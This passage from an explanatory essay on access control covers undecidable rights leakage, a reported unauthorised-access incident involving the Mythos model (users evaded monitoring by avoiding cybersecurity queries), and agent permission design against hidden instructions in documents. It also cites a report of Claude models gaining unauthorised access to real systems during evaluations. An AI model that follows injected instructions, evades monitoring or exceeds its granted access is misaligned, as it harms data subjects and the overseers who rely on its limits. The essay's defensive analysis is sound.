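and the person's total access is the union over every chain that starts with them. Here there is one link. If the server runs any script, T₁ contains everything and the contractor gets all of G, including the patient records. If it runs only approved tests, the contractor gets only what those tests return.

The formula explains why a review of D's access list can miss the problem. The list correctly includes the test server's role, but the fault is in T₁, a setting on a different machine. The hospital would also have trouble finding the fault, since its agreement is with the company and it may not know the contractor exists.

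Some chains of access exist only briefly. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models an indirect read, in which one subject uses another's permission to read a file. The command adds the read permission to the access matrix and then removes it, so the matrix is identical before and after. Similarly, when someone on a cloud platform takes on a role for an hour, an auditor who later looks only at current permissions won't find that access and has to check the logs.

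### Can anyone prove that a right will never leak?

People also change the access matrix permanently by creating accounts, sharing files and assigning roles. Before granting a permission, the company wants to know whether any later sequence of such changes could give that permission to the wrong person. Harrison and colleagues called this the safety question and proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system.

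Each of their systems has an access matrix and a finite list of commands. A command checks for certain permissions and, if they are present, performs a series of basic operations, which can add or delete a permission, or create or destroy a subject or an object. A configuration is unsafe for a permission if some sequence of commands can put that permission in a cell that lacked it.

The proof uses a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Harrison and colleagues represented each cell of the tape as a subject and made each subject the owner of the next to keep the cells in order. Permissions that a subject held over itself recorded the symbol in its cell and the state of the machine. Commands then changed these permissions exactly as the machine would change its tape. A particular permission leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final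 state, and no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will do so.

Restrictions on the commands make the question decidable, though not always practical:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm decide? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | – |
| Each command performs one basic operation | Yes | NP-complete if the commands are part of the input, so probably very slow in the worst case |
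| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes | Complete for polynomial space, so probably exponential time |
| The specific system of Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Yes | Time proportional to the size of the system |

The one-operation restriction excludes most real systems, because creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. The last row comes from *Foundational Results*, a chapter in the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*. The chapter shows that a designer can get an answer quickly by choosing the rules for passing on permissions carefully enough.

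Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper. First, the proof for one-operation systems assumed that deletions could be ignored. They can matter, because the paper's definition counts a permission that someone loses and then regains as leaked. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the result stands. The second error concerned leaks of a permission over one particular object. They also proved that it is undecidable in general whether a named person could ever gain a named permission over a named object, which is the question a hospital would ask.

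This limits what AWS's policy solver can guarantee, because it checks only the current policies, while safety depends on every set of policies that people could turn them into. It is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe. The company can rerun the solver after each change. It can also make future policies easier to predict by removing most people's permission to create roles or pass them on.

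The owner of a file can always give others access to it, so a test that includes the owner will always find a leak. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trusted people from the matrix before asking whether anyone else could leak the permission. For M, the company would remove the key's administrators and check whether the engineer could still get the weights. The answer depends on whom the company decided to trust, which often includes people at other companies.

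### The Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave only a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of outsiders had been using it since the day of the announcement.

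The account came from one person familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared reprisal. According to the extract in Slashdot's post of the same title, the users belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members look for information about unreleased models. They used bots to search sites such as GitHub for details that AI companies had left unsecured.

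The person already had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a company for which they had done contract work. Bloomberg did not name that company. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI developers with training, had exposed details of that format. To keep Anthropic from noticing, the group reportedly avoided cybersecurity questions and gave Mythos tasks such as building simple websites.

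Anthropic confirmed much less. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* quotes no detail about the method.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment | Anthropic |
| It had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems | Anthropic |
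| The group could use Mythos | The unnamed person, with screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
| Access began on 7 April | The unnamed person |
| The group used a contractor's permission and guessed the location with the help of the Mercor details | The unnamed person |
| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | The unnamed person |

The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but it can't show how or when they got it. Anthropic's statement that it detected no breach outside the vendor's environment is compatible with everything the person told Bloomberg, because the access reportedly took place inside that environment.

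In the extract from Bloomberg, details from the breach at Mercor helped the group find the model, but the permission to use it came from contract work. Without the breach, a contractor who knew how Anthropic named its other models might still have found it by guessing. Some later articles went further than this evidence. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces a chain of causes from a compromised open-source tool, LiteLLM, to the Mercor breach and then to Anthropic. The Insider's Russian-language *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели* reports that the head of the cybersecurity company SmartTech called the incident probable misuse of access, not a classic hack. His description fits the published account better than the chain of causes does.

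Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) asks why anyone should assume that foreign intelligence agencies didn't have access too. The question is fair, but the incident gives no direct evidence either way. The reports describe people querying a model on someone else's servers and don't suggest that they had the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access once it knew which account to close.

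### Which layers were independent?

On paper, Mythos had four protections: Anthropic had a list of approved organisations, the vendor's environment required a login, few people knew the model's location, and Anthropic could monitor for suspicious use. If the unnamed person's account is accurate, together these provided little more than one layer of protection.

Only the login checked users' identity, and the contractor could pass it. The list of approved organisations was apparently not enforced separately at that address, because permission for other evaluation work also gave access to Mythos. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* makes a similar criticism, that Anthropic relied on vendor environments instead of technical controls. Hiding the location relied on what Saltzer and Schroeder called "ignorance", which stops working for everybody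 once one person finds out. Tymshare's billing file had also been safe only until a customer learned its name. Monitoring may have been a separate layer, but it evidently flagged only dangerous questions, and the group didn't ask any.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose three layers each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of cases.

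Now suppose one credential opens all three, and thieves steal it 5% of the time. When they have it, the layers don't matter. When they don't, the old figure applies:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

The risk is about 51 times higher, although no single layer has become weaker in itself. The same method gives the effect of possible improvements:

| Arrangement | Chance that everything fails |
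|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| One credential opens two of the three | 0.6% |
| One credential opens all three | 5.1% |
| The same, but each layer fails only 1% of the time | 5.0% |
| The same as the 5.1% case, but thieves steal the credential only 1% of the time | 1.1% |
| The same as the 5.1% case, plus a fourth layer that the credential does not open | 0.5% |

Making every layer ten times more reliable hardly helps, because almost all the risk comes from the credential. Adding one layer that the credential doesn't open cuts the risk by 90%, even if that layer also fails 10% of the time. For M, the new layer could be a second approval from someone whose account the first person can't control, or a key policy that the storage administrators can't edit.

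These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get. The number of people with access is easier to estimate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, puts the number of companies with access at 40 and quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people across them probably had it. If each of 5,000 people had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be

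1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

With 40 people it would be 0.4%. Lindner's claim that a leak was nearly inevitable is stronger than this example supports, but he was right to count people rather than companies. Vetted-user programmes approve organisations, and insider vetting at Anthropic would not cover those organisations' staff, or a vendor's contractors, unless the contracts required it.

### What should an AI agent be allowed to do?

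An AI agent is a deputy that many people can confuse. It works for a user, has its own permissions, and reads emails, web pages and documents written by strangers. If the agent follows text in any of these that looks like an instruction, a stranger with no permissions can use the agent's permissions. The same mechanism destroyed Tymshare's bills. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies Hardy's argument to agents and predicts that they will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". This is a forecast from a company that sells software security products.

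When it acts for someone, an agent should therefore have at most

U & A & T

where U is what the user may do, A is what the agent may do for anyone, and T is what the task needs. Suppose a researcher on the hospital's list asks the company's agent to count the failed treatments in D.

| Action | User | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read customer contracts | No | Yes | No | Refused |
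| Delete the researcher's old files | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Send email outside the company | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

Without U, the researcher could use the agent to read the contracts. Without A, every agent would inherit all its user's permissions, and an agent's mistake could delete years of work. T matters most in the last row, where both the researcher and the agent are allowed to send email. A check on their permissions alone would let the agent email patient records to a stranger whose instructions it had found in a document.

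The formula U & A & T needs one exception. Like the compiler, an agent has some tasks of its own, such as writing to a log that its user must not be able to change. The formula would block this because the user has no right to write to the log. The company should give the agent a separate, narrow permission to write to the log, which the agent should never use to carry out a user's request.

Working out T is the hard part, because someone has to turn the researcher's request, an ordinary sentence, into a list of permitted actions. If the agent writes the list after it has read outside documents, an instruction hidden in one of them can add actions to it. It is safer to have a program that sees only the researcher's request write the list before the agent reads anything from outside, and to let the researcher add to it later. But each addition interrupts somebody, and users who have to approve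 50 small actions a day will probably stop reading them, like the reviewers who approve emergency overrides in bulk.

Operators also have to enforce an agent's limits from outside the agent, because telling it what the limits are doesn't guarantee that it will stay within them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

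### Credentials for one task

The simplest way to give an agent access is to hand over the user's password or a permanent key. The agent then has all of U for as long as the key works, and the logs can't distinguish its actions from the user's. Authenticated delegation replaces the key with a signed token that records who delegated what to whom. For the researcher's request, it could work like this:

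1. The researcher logs in and asks for the count.
2. An authorisation service calculates U & A & T and issues a token. It names the researcher and the agent, permits reading D for a registered research project, and expires after 15 minutes.
3. The agent sends the token with each request to the storage service.
4. The storage service checks the signature, the expiry time and the hospital's list, which may have changed since step 2, before it releases any records.
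5. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, it requests a new token with the same permissions or fewer.

Ordinary programs already use much of this technology. For example, the company could enforce T with an AWS session policy. OAuth, the standard behind many "connect your account" buttons, lets people give a program a limited, expiring token instead of their password. Its Token Exchange extension, published in 2020, can record both the user and the program acting for them. When several programs act in turn, the token can list them all, but the standard requires the enforcement point to consider only the current one. The list of earlier programs therefore doesn't reduce permissions, and the company would have to reduce them at each step, as in the procedure above.

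That experience shows that such tokens work at scale, but most of it comes from programs whose developers specified their actions in advance. An agent chooses its actions while it runs, so nobody knows beforehand exactly which permissions it will need. Karp's message suggests another approach, in which the user gives the service a verifiable credential, a signed digital statement, for the file it needs. As with Hardy's tickets, the service would not need permission to read everybody's files.

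Giving a token a short lifetime limits a theft but doesn't make it harmless. A key that works for 90 days gives a thief 8,640 times as long as a token that works for 15 minutes. But a program that reads 100 records a second can still copy 90,000 records in 15 minutes, which may be all of D. The storage service also needs to limit how many records each token can read, based on the task.

Even narrow tokens can't stop an agent from misusing two permissions that it needs for its task. If the researcher asks it to count the failed treatments and email the result to a colleague at another hospital, T has to include both reading D and sending email. A hidden instruction could then get the agent to send the records instead of the count. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk relate freedom from confused-deputy attacks to information-flow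 integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence something that people rely on. Applying this to the agent would mean tracking who could have written the text it has read, as some of the labels for training data do. Once the agent has read a document from outside, the email program could hold every message until the researcher has seen the recipient and the full text. The researcher would notice within seconds if 90,000 patient records were attached to an email meant to contain one number.
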